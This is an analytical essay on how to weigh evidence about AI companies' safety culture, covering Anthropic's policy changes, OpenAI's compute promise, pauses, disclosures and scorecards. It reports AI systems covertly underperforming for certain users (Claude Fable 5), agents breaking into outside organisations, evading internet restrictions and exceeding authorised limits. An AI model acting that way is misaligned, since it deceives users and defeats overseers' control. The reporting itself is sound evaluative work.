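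His most useful step was putting his views on record before he started. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He declined to promise that his views wouldn't move towards those of his new colleagues, since he might learn that they were right. If his views change, anyone can compare them with what he wrote in November 2025 and ask what new evidence persuaded him.

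## Motivated reasoning among critics and former staff

Critics of a company have interests that may bias them, just as employees who defend it may be protecting their shares, friendships and belief that they are doing good. A campaigner who calls a company reckless will probably attract more readers and donations than one who calls it slightly better than its rivals. Someone whose friends all despise the company may lose standing by praising it, and a competitor who attacks it may win its customers and recruits. The criticism may still be true, but these interests are a reason to check it as carefully as praise.

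### What different critics want

Critics who make the same accusation can want opposite things. Some want companies to stop building more powerful AI, and think Anthropic makes the race to build it look respectable. Others want less regulation, and fear that Anthropic's warnings will bring more. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has accused Amodei of wanting a DMV for AI, a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

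In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker went on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. According to Fortune (2026), he said "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this as evidence of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone would control access to the most powerful AI. Amodei answered with a long post defending how the company approaches regulation and talks about risk.

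Baker's story is a second-hand report, like a friend's assurance that Anthropic is careful. If several people heard Amodei, he probably said something like it. But he might have been boasting, or warning that one company could end up with far too much power, and no one can tell which without the rest of the conversation.

Jensen Huang has a commercial interest, because his company Nvidia sells AI chips and Amodei supports limits on selling them to China. A year before Baker's story, an interviewer told Amodei that Huang says Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the whole industry. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei vehemently denied it. Huang can't directly know Amodei's motives, and Amodei would deny the charge whether or not it was true, so the exchange is very weak evidence about those motives.

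Former employees have often given up money, colleagues and a job that many people would envy, so concluding that they were wrong to leave would hurt. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods such as toasters, let them choose one of two as a gift, and asked them to rate the goods again. They rated the one they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that some of this change would appear even if nobody's tastes had shifted, because a choice reveals preferences that a rough first rating can miss. Later experiments that avoided this problem still found some effect. The effect should also influence people who stay at a company, since they have made a choice too. But people can resist it, as Jacob Coxon seemed to when he said, two months after resigning from Anthropic, that he wasn't sure he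 had been right.

Amodei is himself a former employee who criticises his old company. In The Singju Post's transcript of the 2025 interview, he says he started Anthropic because the places he had worked weren't really run to do good. He says they told recruits a story about doing good that he came to think "was not sincere". The interviewer took him to mean OpenAI, and he didn't object. Amodei had worked closely with OpenAI's leaders, so he is a good witness to what they were like. But he also had a resignation to justify and ran a rival that competed for the same recruits, and he named no particular decision or lie.

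The interviewer asked Amodei why someone who worried about safety would leave OpenAI when he had led the GPT-3 project and, for a time, had half of the company's computing power. Amodei replied that training the models hadn't given him control over releases, governance or what the company told the public. His answer is plausible, though it also means he helped build what he was criticising.

In the same interview, Amodei cited xAI's Grok as an example of models going wrong. Grok had posted antisemitic messages publicly that month, so people could check this without relying on a competitor's account.

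### Whether every safety measure is marketing

Some critics think Anthropic's safety measures are marketing. On this view, a warning makes its models sound powerful, a pause makes the company look responsible, and a disclosure makes it look honest. If a critic who holds this view would also treat silence, a refusal to pause, and secrecy as signs of recklessness, nothing Anthropic does could improve her opinion of it.

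That breaks a rule of probability. Your belief today should equal the average of the beliefs you might hold after seeing the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely you think each outcome is. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 40% chance that a company is careful, and that a careful company would pause in a certain situation 60% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time. She should then expect a pause 42% of the time. Her belief that the company is careful should rise to 57% if it pauses and fall to 28% if it doesn't.

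A critic can argue that careless companies often pause for the publicity, which makes a pause weaker evidence that a company is careful. But then a failure to pause must also be weaker evidence that a company is careless. If careless companies pause as often as careful ones, neither pausing nor failing to pause is evidence of how careful a company is. A supporter breaks the same rule if he takes a pause as proof that the company is careful and a failure to pause as proof that it didn't need one.

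Outsiders can test the marketing argument by asking which measures cost the company more than the publicity was worth. A company that cared only about money would refuse a delay that lost it $300 million in sales and earned it $50 million worth of goodwill, unless the delay paid off in some other way, such as by avoiding a lawsuit. Outsiders rarely know the real figures, but they can often tell when a measure was cheap.

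Amodei defended his sincerity in the interview by saying, roughly, that he kept warning about AI despite the danger to his company, and that other executives attacked him every time. The table compares some of the downsides he described with what Anthropic might have gained.

| What Anthropic did | What it cost | What it may have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Warned about the dangers of AI | Attacks from officials and other executives | Attention and a reputation for honesty |
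| Supported limits on chip sales to China | Much the same | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Anger among some officials | Goodwill from safety-minded recruits and customers |
| Published its research on how models work inside | Rivals could copy commercially useful methods | Scientific standing and recruits |

Supporting the chip limits is the weakest evidence of sincerity, since they hurt Anthropic's rivals. Opposing the ban on state laws is better evidence, because those laws would bind Anthropic too. But Amodei wanted them to be "narrowly focused on transparency", which would make them fairly easy to obey.

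Other employees insist that their fears are real, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did after Coxon resigned. They are probably telling the truth, but this doesn't fully answer the marketing charge, because a company can use its employees' sincere fears in its advertising.

Amodei complained that his critics imputed "bizarre motives" to him. He then did much the same to them, saying that opponents of regulation had dollar signs in their eyes and that some enthusiasts for faster progress were "just full of adrenaline". He also contrasted the $20 trillion of capital he saw behind faster AI with Anthropic's $60 billion value. In November 2026 Anthropic raised more than $60 billion by going public, so by his own reasoning people should now be warier of what he says.

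### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's critics found a more specific complaint. The company had released its Claude Fable 5 model with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. One paragraph revealed that Fable would deliberately give weaker answers to people asking for help building frontier language models, without telling them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that recent models could speed up their own development. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company didn't want to help "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

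Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called Anthropic's hidden capability limits on Claude Fable 5 "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes him as saying that they "massively and profoundly" raised the standing of the argument that AI companies have hyped up safety as an excuse to act like monopolists. Ball was saying that the limits made an existing argument more credible. This claim is narrower and easier to assess than a charge that Anthropic's safety policies are anticompetitive.

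He was right that they made it somewhat more credible. The limits affected only about 0.03% of traffic by Anthropic's estimate, so they did the company little harm, and they fell on its competitors. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. If the danger is AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's own research is dangerous too, unless one already trusts Anthropic more than everyone else. Anthropic also kept these limits secret, which is suspicious because Fable openly switches users to a weaker model when it limits its help with cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic might have feared that people would reword their requests if they knew about the limits, but they could do that with biology as well.

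Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic had already raised the worry in October 2024, when it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve. It had also disclosed the limits itself, which a company intent on sabotage would be unlikely to do, although the disclosure was in a 319-page document that few people would read. Within about a day it apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought the company should stop refusing these requests altogether. The apology shows little about motives, since the company may have wanted to avoid losing customers who felt cheated.

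Many commenters expressed views that suited their position. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and depended on access to the best closed ones, called Anthropic "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist before leaving, wrote that he had been predicting this for eight months. He joked that Claude would turn "a bit dumb" when people used AI to study Alzheimer's disease, though the limits Anthropic had described were on work such as training infrastructure and chip design for large models. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the release "super exciting" and its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The objections that should count most came from AI safety experts who, according to Goldman, usually side with Anthropic.

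### Four claims from the November 2025 post

In November 2025, a critic who thinks Anthropic is speeding up a race that could end in human extinction published a long post called *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. Some of the post's evidence comes from unnamed sources, but readers can check several of its claims against what Anthropic and Amodei published or said.

The author wrote that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause training, and had never announced the change. He was right that it went unannounced. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it described eleven notable changes, and dropping this commitment was not among them. The company said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which could itself force a pause. But a company that has planned for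 a pause is more likely to carry one out, so readers would have wanted to know that the planning commitment was gone.

He was also right when he wrote that Anthropic had quietly dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger before it trained models at the current level. In March 2025 the company wrote in the changelog at the back of the policy that it had "decided not to maintain" this commitment because it added needless complexity. The entry for the same update on Anthropic's public web page about policy changes mentions only "minor updates" and leaves the decision out.

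The third claim is about employees who might steal a model. In May 2025, a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its policy so that its security standard no longer had to protect against "sophisticated insiders". The policy had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The author listed the change among commitments that Anthropic's leaders had "quietly walked back". The timing is awkward, but Anthropic had announced the change on the web page and given its reasons in the changelog. Readers may still doubt that it was "minor", as the company called it.

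Finally, the author quoted Amodei as seeing "absolutely no evidence" that people will be unable to control AI, and asked what would ever persuade Anthropic to sound the alarm. The quotation is accurate, but Amodei went on to partly answer that question. He said that if models became much more powerful while the methods for controlling them stayed the same, he would tell everyone, including China, to stop building them. The author could fairly have called this inadequate, since it was a remark in an interview and not a company rule, but he should have mentioned it.

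### The replies to the post

One reader complained that the author hadn't said what "untrustworthy" meant. Anthropic might be untrustworthy compared with other AI companies, with companies in general or with most people, and each comparison would need different evidence. He wanted the author to name the standards a company should meet and show where Anthropic had broken them. He would have preferred fewer claims with better support, because that would make it harder to deny what the company had done.

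This reader also listed statements where he couldn't separate evidence from inference. One was that Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, "would have known" that he was wrong about New York's RAISE Act. Clark had said that fines under the bill were a real risk to smaller companies. That was at best misleading, because the bill covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. The author called it a lie, but he had no direct evidence of what Clark knew. Another was that Anthropic is now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. Testing that would require comparing how the two companies divide their staff, computing power and executives' time.

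The reader disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. This doesn't undermine his objections, since an OpenAI shareholder has little to gain from defending Anthropic. His friendship with people the author had previously criticised is a better reason for caution. He also wondered whether the author's Russian background had made him quick to suspect powerful institutions. The author reasonably objected, since his background has no bearing on whether Anthropic dropped a commitment. It was equally unhelpful when someone on the other side attributed the sceptical replies to "profound cognitive dissonance".

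The author answered that a description can be simple and still be true. He asked which facts he had got wrong and offered to correct them. When someone pointed out that a quotation he had attributed to an Anthropic employee was another person's memory of a conversation, he deleted it and apologised. A critic who corrects his errors in public deserves more trust on his remaining claims. He had also conceded in the post that the other frontier AI companies were even worse.

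His best argument for listing so many incidents was that they form a pattern. He thought that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their changes of mind would go in all directions, but they kept moving towards less restraint. If each change to a policy were as likely to tighten it as to loosen it, the chance that at least eight of ten changes would loosen it would be only about 5%. But eight changes that loosened the policy would not be unusual if a critic had left out eight others that tightened it.

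Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its safety policy. It added the threshold for AI research in 2024, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. But in 2024 it also lengthened one of the intervals between full assessments of a model from three months to six. Since July 2026 it has had to show unredacted risk reports to only 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Nobody seems to have counted every change and judged how much each one matters. Even a clear trend toward loosening could be explained by either caution and inexperience when the company wrote its first policy or later commercial pressure, since both would probably lead a company to loosen its rules.

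Another reader suspected that the two sides mostly disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can't forgive even an honest company for speeding it up, while someone who thinks this is unlikely may see the same company as a fairly responsible business. In that case, they could agree on every fact in the post and still reach different verdicts without motivated reasoning on either side.

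### A critic who changed his mind

In an undated post, the blogger awestover wrote that he had been "too critical of Anthropic specifically". He had objected that Amodei puts the chance of AI causing something close to human extinction at around 25% and builds AI anyway. He still thinks Amodei's conduct doesn't fit those beliefs, but he is now glad that Amodei states them openly. He argues that if critics punish people for admitting that their work is dangerous, those people may find it easier to stop believing in the danger than to change their work.

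If Anthropic gets more abuse for disclosing its hidden limits than another company gets for never mentioning its own, companies will learn to disclose less. That effect is a good reason not to punish candour, but it doesn't show that the criticism was false, and Amodei can deserve blame for his conduct even if he deserves credit for his honesty.

He also now thinks that people who insist on improving AI's capabilities should do it at Anthropic or, as a second choice, Google DeepMind, because of their better safety culture and costly signals of concern. He says that both have safety teams and that OpenAI, as far as he knew, did not. OpenAI did have safety researchers in October 2026, when it dismissed three of them. He may have been right about OpenAI when he wrote, but a critic who tries to be fairer to one company can easily become less fair to another.

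### Changing the company's name

Critics and supporters can test their reasoning by imagining the same evidence about a different company. Suppose OpenAI had secretly weakened ChatGPT's answers to people building rival models, mentioned this in a very long document, and apologised a day later. An admirer of Anthropic who would call that sabotage should say the same of Fable. Someone who repeats Baker's story about Amodei could ask whether they'd believe an Anthropic investor who had heard from trusted friends that Sam Altman had said the same thing. A critic who dismisses a pause at Anthropic as marketing should ask whether they would say the same of an equally expensive pause at Meta or xAI.

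Some people probably fail this test over Amodei's remarks about OpenAI. Anyone who accepts his word that OpenAI's story was insincere, but rejects the November post because "untrustworthy" is too vague, is applying a double standard. The post gives far more detail than Amodei did in that interview.

People can still fairly reach different verdicts on two companies. As in the earlier worked example, the same complaint can leave a company with a good record looking probably careful and a company with a mixed record looking probably careless, even though the complaint's likelihood ratio is the same for both. A critic who uses a different ratio for each company needs a specific reason, such as evidence that staff at one of them risk more by speaking.

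One test for motivated reasoning is to ask whether you would judge a rival company the same way on the same evidence. Someone who believes every accusation against every company will pass this test and often be wrong. People who already know which company the evidence is about can also usually persuade themselves that they would have judged a rival the same way. The test works better if a friend removes the company's name from the evidence first, although anyone who follows the industry closely will often guess it.

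## What a company's conduct shows about its safety culture

Removing the company's name from a story helps only if the story contains something that careful and careless companies would do differently. Conduct is often better evidence of whether a company is careful than praise or complaint, but some conduct is as easy as talk, since any company can set up a safety team and publish its principles.

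### Signals that a careless company wouldn't send

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can recognise able workers when they can't observe ability and every applicant claims to have it. He answered that able workers can show their ability by doing something that wouldn't be worthwhile for less able workers. Suppose a degree adds $200,000 to a worker's lifetime earnings. Getting one costs an able student $100,000 in fees and effort, but costs a less able student $300,000 because she has to work much harder. Only able students will get degrees, so employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing useful.

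This works because $200,000 lies between the two costs. If a degree cost everyone $100,000, everyone would get one, and if it cost everyone $300,000, nobody would, so employers would learn nothing in either case. A costly signal is an action that shows commitment because it wouldn't be worthwhile for someone uncommitted, so a high cost alone isn't enough.

Suppose that delaying a model for six weeks would lose an AI company $200 million in sales and earn it $50 million worth of goodwill. A careful company also values the reduced danger to the public at $250 million, and a careless one doesn't value it at all. Only the careful company will delay. But if both are about to sell shares on the stock market, and avoiding an accident before the sale is worth another $180 million to each, the careless company gets $230 million in benefits for $200 million and delays too. The delay then no longer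 shows which company is which. (These numbers are invented.)

Legal duties can have the same effect as a stock market listing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published safety framework. It is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a model, but lawsuits and bad publicity could cost far more.

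The claim that a company is safety conscious therefore leads to predictions like these, each with rival explanations:

| What a careful company would do | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safety promise once it becomes expensive | Legal duty, or fear of public embarrassment |
| Hold back a model it could profitably sell | The model is a poor product, or a listing is near |
| Report its own accidents before anyone else does | The victim or a regulator is about to find out |
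| Give safety teams enough people and computing power | The work also improves the product, or the company uses the word "safety" loosely |

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised alignment research 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", spread "over the next four years". The promise was less than it sounds because it didn't cover computing power acquired later. If OpenAI tripled its supply, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the total.

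The timing was vague too. A source quoted in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said nobody ever told the Superalignment team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team received far less than 20%. Tech Brew reports that the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

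A share that low in the first year fits the most lenient reading of the promise, under which OpenAI could in theory still keep its word by spending the rest before July 2027. OpenAI had also said that it expected other teams to contribute to the work. But it disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and a company that planned to spend most of the money at the end would be unlikely to do that without explaining who would spend it.

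OpenAI's refusals to give the Superalignment team more chips are better evidence of its safety culture than the percentage. Researchers could ask for extra chips between the quarterly budget meetings, and Kahn's sources said executives routinely turned the team down. If leaders had meant their promise but defined it badly, they would presumably have agreed to more of these requests. Several sources said the shortages got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, when Sutskever lost his influence. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If so, office politics can't be the whole explanation.

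OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. If it had kept the promise, it could have ended the argument by publishing a number, so its silence counts against it. The episode is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders in 2023 and 2024 gave safety research low priority when chips were scarce. It is weaker evidence about the company now because Bob McGrew and Mira Murati, the executives whom sources connected with the refusals, left in September 2024, though Altman still runs OpenAI.

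### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a set of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of danger, the company would need stronger safeguards before going further. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

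The promise always had an exception, which later grew broader, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, the company could consider lowering its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would also have had to press the US government to act.

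Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Some tougher measures, such as security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promised to adopt them alone. In return, the company promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a public list of safety goals, though it said the goals weren't hard commitments.

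Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one didn't produce the clear warning that might have persuaded others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since a report by the think tank RAND described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

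Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a different emphasis in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without something like a pause, perhaps for years. He thought such a pause would be a mistake if rivals carried on. The policy therefore put pressure on the people assessing a model to conclude that it hadn't crossed a threshold.

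This is a good argument, because a rule that punishes an honest "yes" gives everyone a motive to find reasons for "no", and the auditors and negotiators described earlier show that people can do this sincerely. Williams and Freund consider two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They conclude that dropping the promise openly was better than either, although they first reacted rather negatively.

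But the timing fits equally well with a careless company dropping an inconvenient promise. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. The new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one and no longer promised the case, though the risk reports may include some of the same analysis. A careful company that found the promise unworkable would also want to change it before it took effect.

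How Anthropic made the change is slightly better evidence of whether it is careful or careless. A careless company could have declared the threshold uncrossed, or relied on the exception in a footnote. Anthropic drew attention to the change and explained it at length, which was more candid than it had been about some earlier revisions. If a careful company in its position would have dropped the promise 60% of the time and a careless one 90%, an outsider who began at even odds should now think there is a 40% chance that Anthropic is careful. That drop is modest, but the change is much stronger evidence for one narrow prediction. Nobody should now expect a written rule to make Anthropic stop for long while its rivals continue.

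People also dispute what Anthropic's staff said about the old policy. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Replying to a similar complaint, Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who promised what, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for people getting the impression of a binding promise. In 2025, an outsider would have made a better prediction by reading the footnote than by asking a friend at the company.

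thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some people now regard AI companies' safety commitments as worthless. That goes too far. In May 2025, under the old policy, Anthropic activated the weapons safeguards although it wasn't sure that its model needed them. Karnofsky says this took work from many teams with other priorities and annoyed customers whose harmless requests got blocked. He is confident that the company would not have done it as well without the policy. The promise changed what Anthropic did when keeping it was expensive but possible.

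The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement for it.

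Some companies weakened their safety frameworks with less explanation than Anthropic gave. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework from 2025. The February draft promised outside testing of xAI's safeguards and set specific danger thresholds, but the August version left out both. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Google DeepMind's revised framework stopped naming the three councils that oversaw safety decisions, and let the company justify a release by arguing that its model added little to the risk from competitors' models.

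### Pauses and delays

In 2026 several companies held back some of their work, most of them after an accident. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. In August it imposed a two-week pause on some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

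These pauses caused delays, but almost any company would stop to look for the fault after its software had attacked another business. Carrying on could have led to a second attack, which a court would have judged harshly. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of a careful culture, though refusing to pause would have strongly suggested carelessness.

OpenAI's behaviour straight after its pause was mixed. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest on its scale. Two days later it began releasing the model, though it limited who could use the most dangerous abilities. An outsider who counts the pause as restraint should also count the release, and ask whether the limits were strict enough to make the release safe.

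OpenAI paused much more of its work later that month, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that the company would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had more safeguards in place. A pause with no end date is a bigger commitment than a two-week one, but OpenAI alone decides when it is confident enough to resume.

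The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more interesting because it stopped a launch. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had called off the public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Holding back a flagship model is expensive, and the news came from a newspaper, so publicity is a less likely motive. However, businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was also preparing its own stock market listing, which another attack could have ruined. But a listing can also encourage a company to launch, since investors like new products, so it doesn't fully explain the decision.

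A company would give better evidence of its safety culture by holding back a model that worked well and that customers wanted, to protect other people. For example, it might hold back a model that obeys its user perfectly but is too good at explaining how to make a virus. A careless company would have little reason to delay such a model unless it feared the law.

Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model, which Amodei announced soon after the company's listing, comes somewhat closer. No rule required it, since Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier. In April, the company had clarified only that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. A delay that nobody can demand is better evidence of a company's present priorities than one it has to make to avoid embarrassment. But it is weak evidence of what the company would do in a harder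 case, such as a year-long delay that would let two rivals overtake it. And since the share price rose on the day of the announcement, the delay may not have felt like much of a sacrifice to the people who approved it.

Meta's evidence is the hardest to judge. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He said this while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so the delay supported his argument. Software is often late for ordinary reasons, and a company can attribute any delay to caution. The claim would be much stronger if Meta had published the original launch date and the test result that changed it.

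### Who disclosed what, and when

A company that reports its own accidents gives critics material, invites lawsuits and alarms customers, so careless companies should be slower to report. To judge how quickly and willingly a company reported an accident, an outsider needs to know when the company discovered it, when it told the public, and whether someone else was about to reveal it. Most announcements leave out at least one of these facts.

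OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI deserves little credit for coming forward, because Hugging Face had already published the news and would have kept looking for the culprit. The week's delay mostly shows poor monitoring, since OpenAI couldn't disclose what it hadn't noticed, and a careful company would have watched its agents closely enough to notice sooner. OpenAI did publish a technical report on 26 August, along with reports by outside investigators.

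On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the incidents went back to April. One model had uploaded a malicious software package to a public code library, and the package ran on 15 systems. These admissions are very probably true because they are specific and embarrassing.

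Whether Anthropic disclosed the break-ins promptly depends on when it found out about them. If it knew in April, it kept three break-ins quiet for about three months and spoke only after OpenAI's incident had made the subject hard to avoid. If OpenAI's incident led it to search its old logs and it published what it found within days, it acted as a careful company would, although a more careful one would have checked the logs in April. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

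By then OpenAI was disclosing some things faster. It had made the 20 September incident public by the 25th. But that same week it disclosed that its agents had probed government websites during the summer, which suggests that the company took weeks either to discover the probing or to report it.

The law only partly explains these disclosures. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. But much of its definition concerns death or injury, so it may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody. The law also doesn't require the company to tell the public.

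An outsider would need the same dates for Google, Meta and xAI, and a company's own announcement rarely gives all of them. Ranking the companies by how many incidents they have admitted would be a mistake, because a company that never searches its logs will have none to disclose. Anthropic's four incidents might mean that its agents misbehave more than other companies' agents do, that it runs more hacking tests, or that it searched its logs more thoroughly.

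### How many people work on safety

In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist asked the big AI companies how many of their staff work on safety. They declined to answer, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate the number. According to Mint's reprint of the column, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It estimated that the four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so about 3.4% worked on safety.

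Glass.ai could have overcounted or undercounted. It counted generously, including safety fellows on temporary contracts, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and participants in schemes that pay for finding security flaws. But it must have missed anyone whose online profile doesn't mention the work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low and again refused to give their own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI, since safety was part of all its key teams. xAI didn't reply.

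The companies may well be right that the estimate is low. But even if Glass.ai found only a third of the safety workers, the true share would be about 10%. That conclusion seems fairly secure if "safety workers" means people who work on safety full time.

It is less clear what share of its staff a careful company would have working on safety. The column mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen, at a company of about 4,000, did most of the work on protein folding that won Google DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize. A small team with plenty of computing power can achieve more than a large one without it. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people but couldn't get the chips it needed, so a headcount would have made the company look more committed than it was.

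Headcounts are also easy to inflate. A company can raise the figure by counting the people who stop its chatbot from swearing as "safety staff", even though their work doesn't make anyone safer from a catastrophe. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its published safety goals. This commitment would be harder to fake if the company also reported how much computing power those staff used.

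The estimate is somewhat out of date, particularly for Anthropic, which Zarkesh says has since moved many researchers from capabilities to safety. Refusing to publish staff numbers is weak evidence of carelessness, because companies have ordinary reasons to keep such numbers from competitors. Still, it is hard to see what a rival would gain from knowing how many people at Google DeepMind work on safety.

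### What scorecards measure

Several organisations combine evidence like this into grades, which people often mistake for measures of how safe a company is. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' written safety frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

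xAI got 75% on "speak-up culture", based on its written commitment to protect whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to the public. That commitment doesn't show that anyone at xAI feels able to speak up, or that the company has ever protected someone who did. Writing such a policy takes almost no effort, and California law now requires some of this protection. OpenAI got 25%, partly because its framework didn't promise not to retaliate. Yet OpenAI's staff criticised their employer more openly in public than xAI's did, at least before the dismissals of October 2026.

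Stelling and colleagues say they score only the text. They warn that a company with good habits and little paperwork may score lower than one with poor habits and thorough paperwork. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised to share. Anthropic earned 50% for its leaders' stated commitment to managing risk, based partly on a promise, since removed, not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI's researchers disclosed this, but it is still a reason for caution about G42's rank.

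The Future of Life Institute looks at a wider range of evidence. For its July 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a voluntary survey of the companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. On existential safety, which covers preparations for controlling AI that could threaten humanity, no company got higher than a D+.

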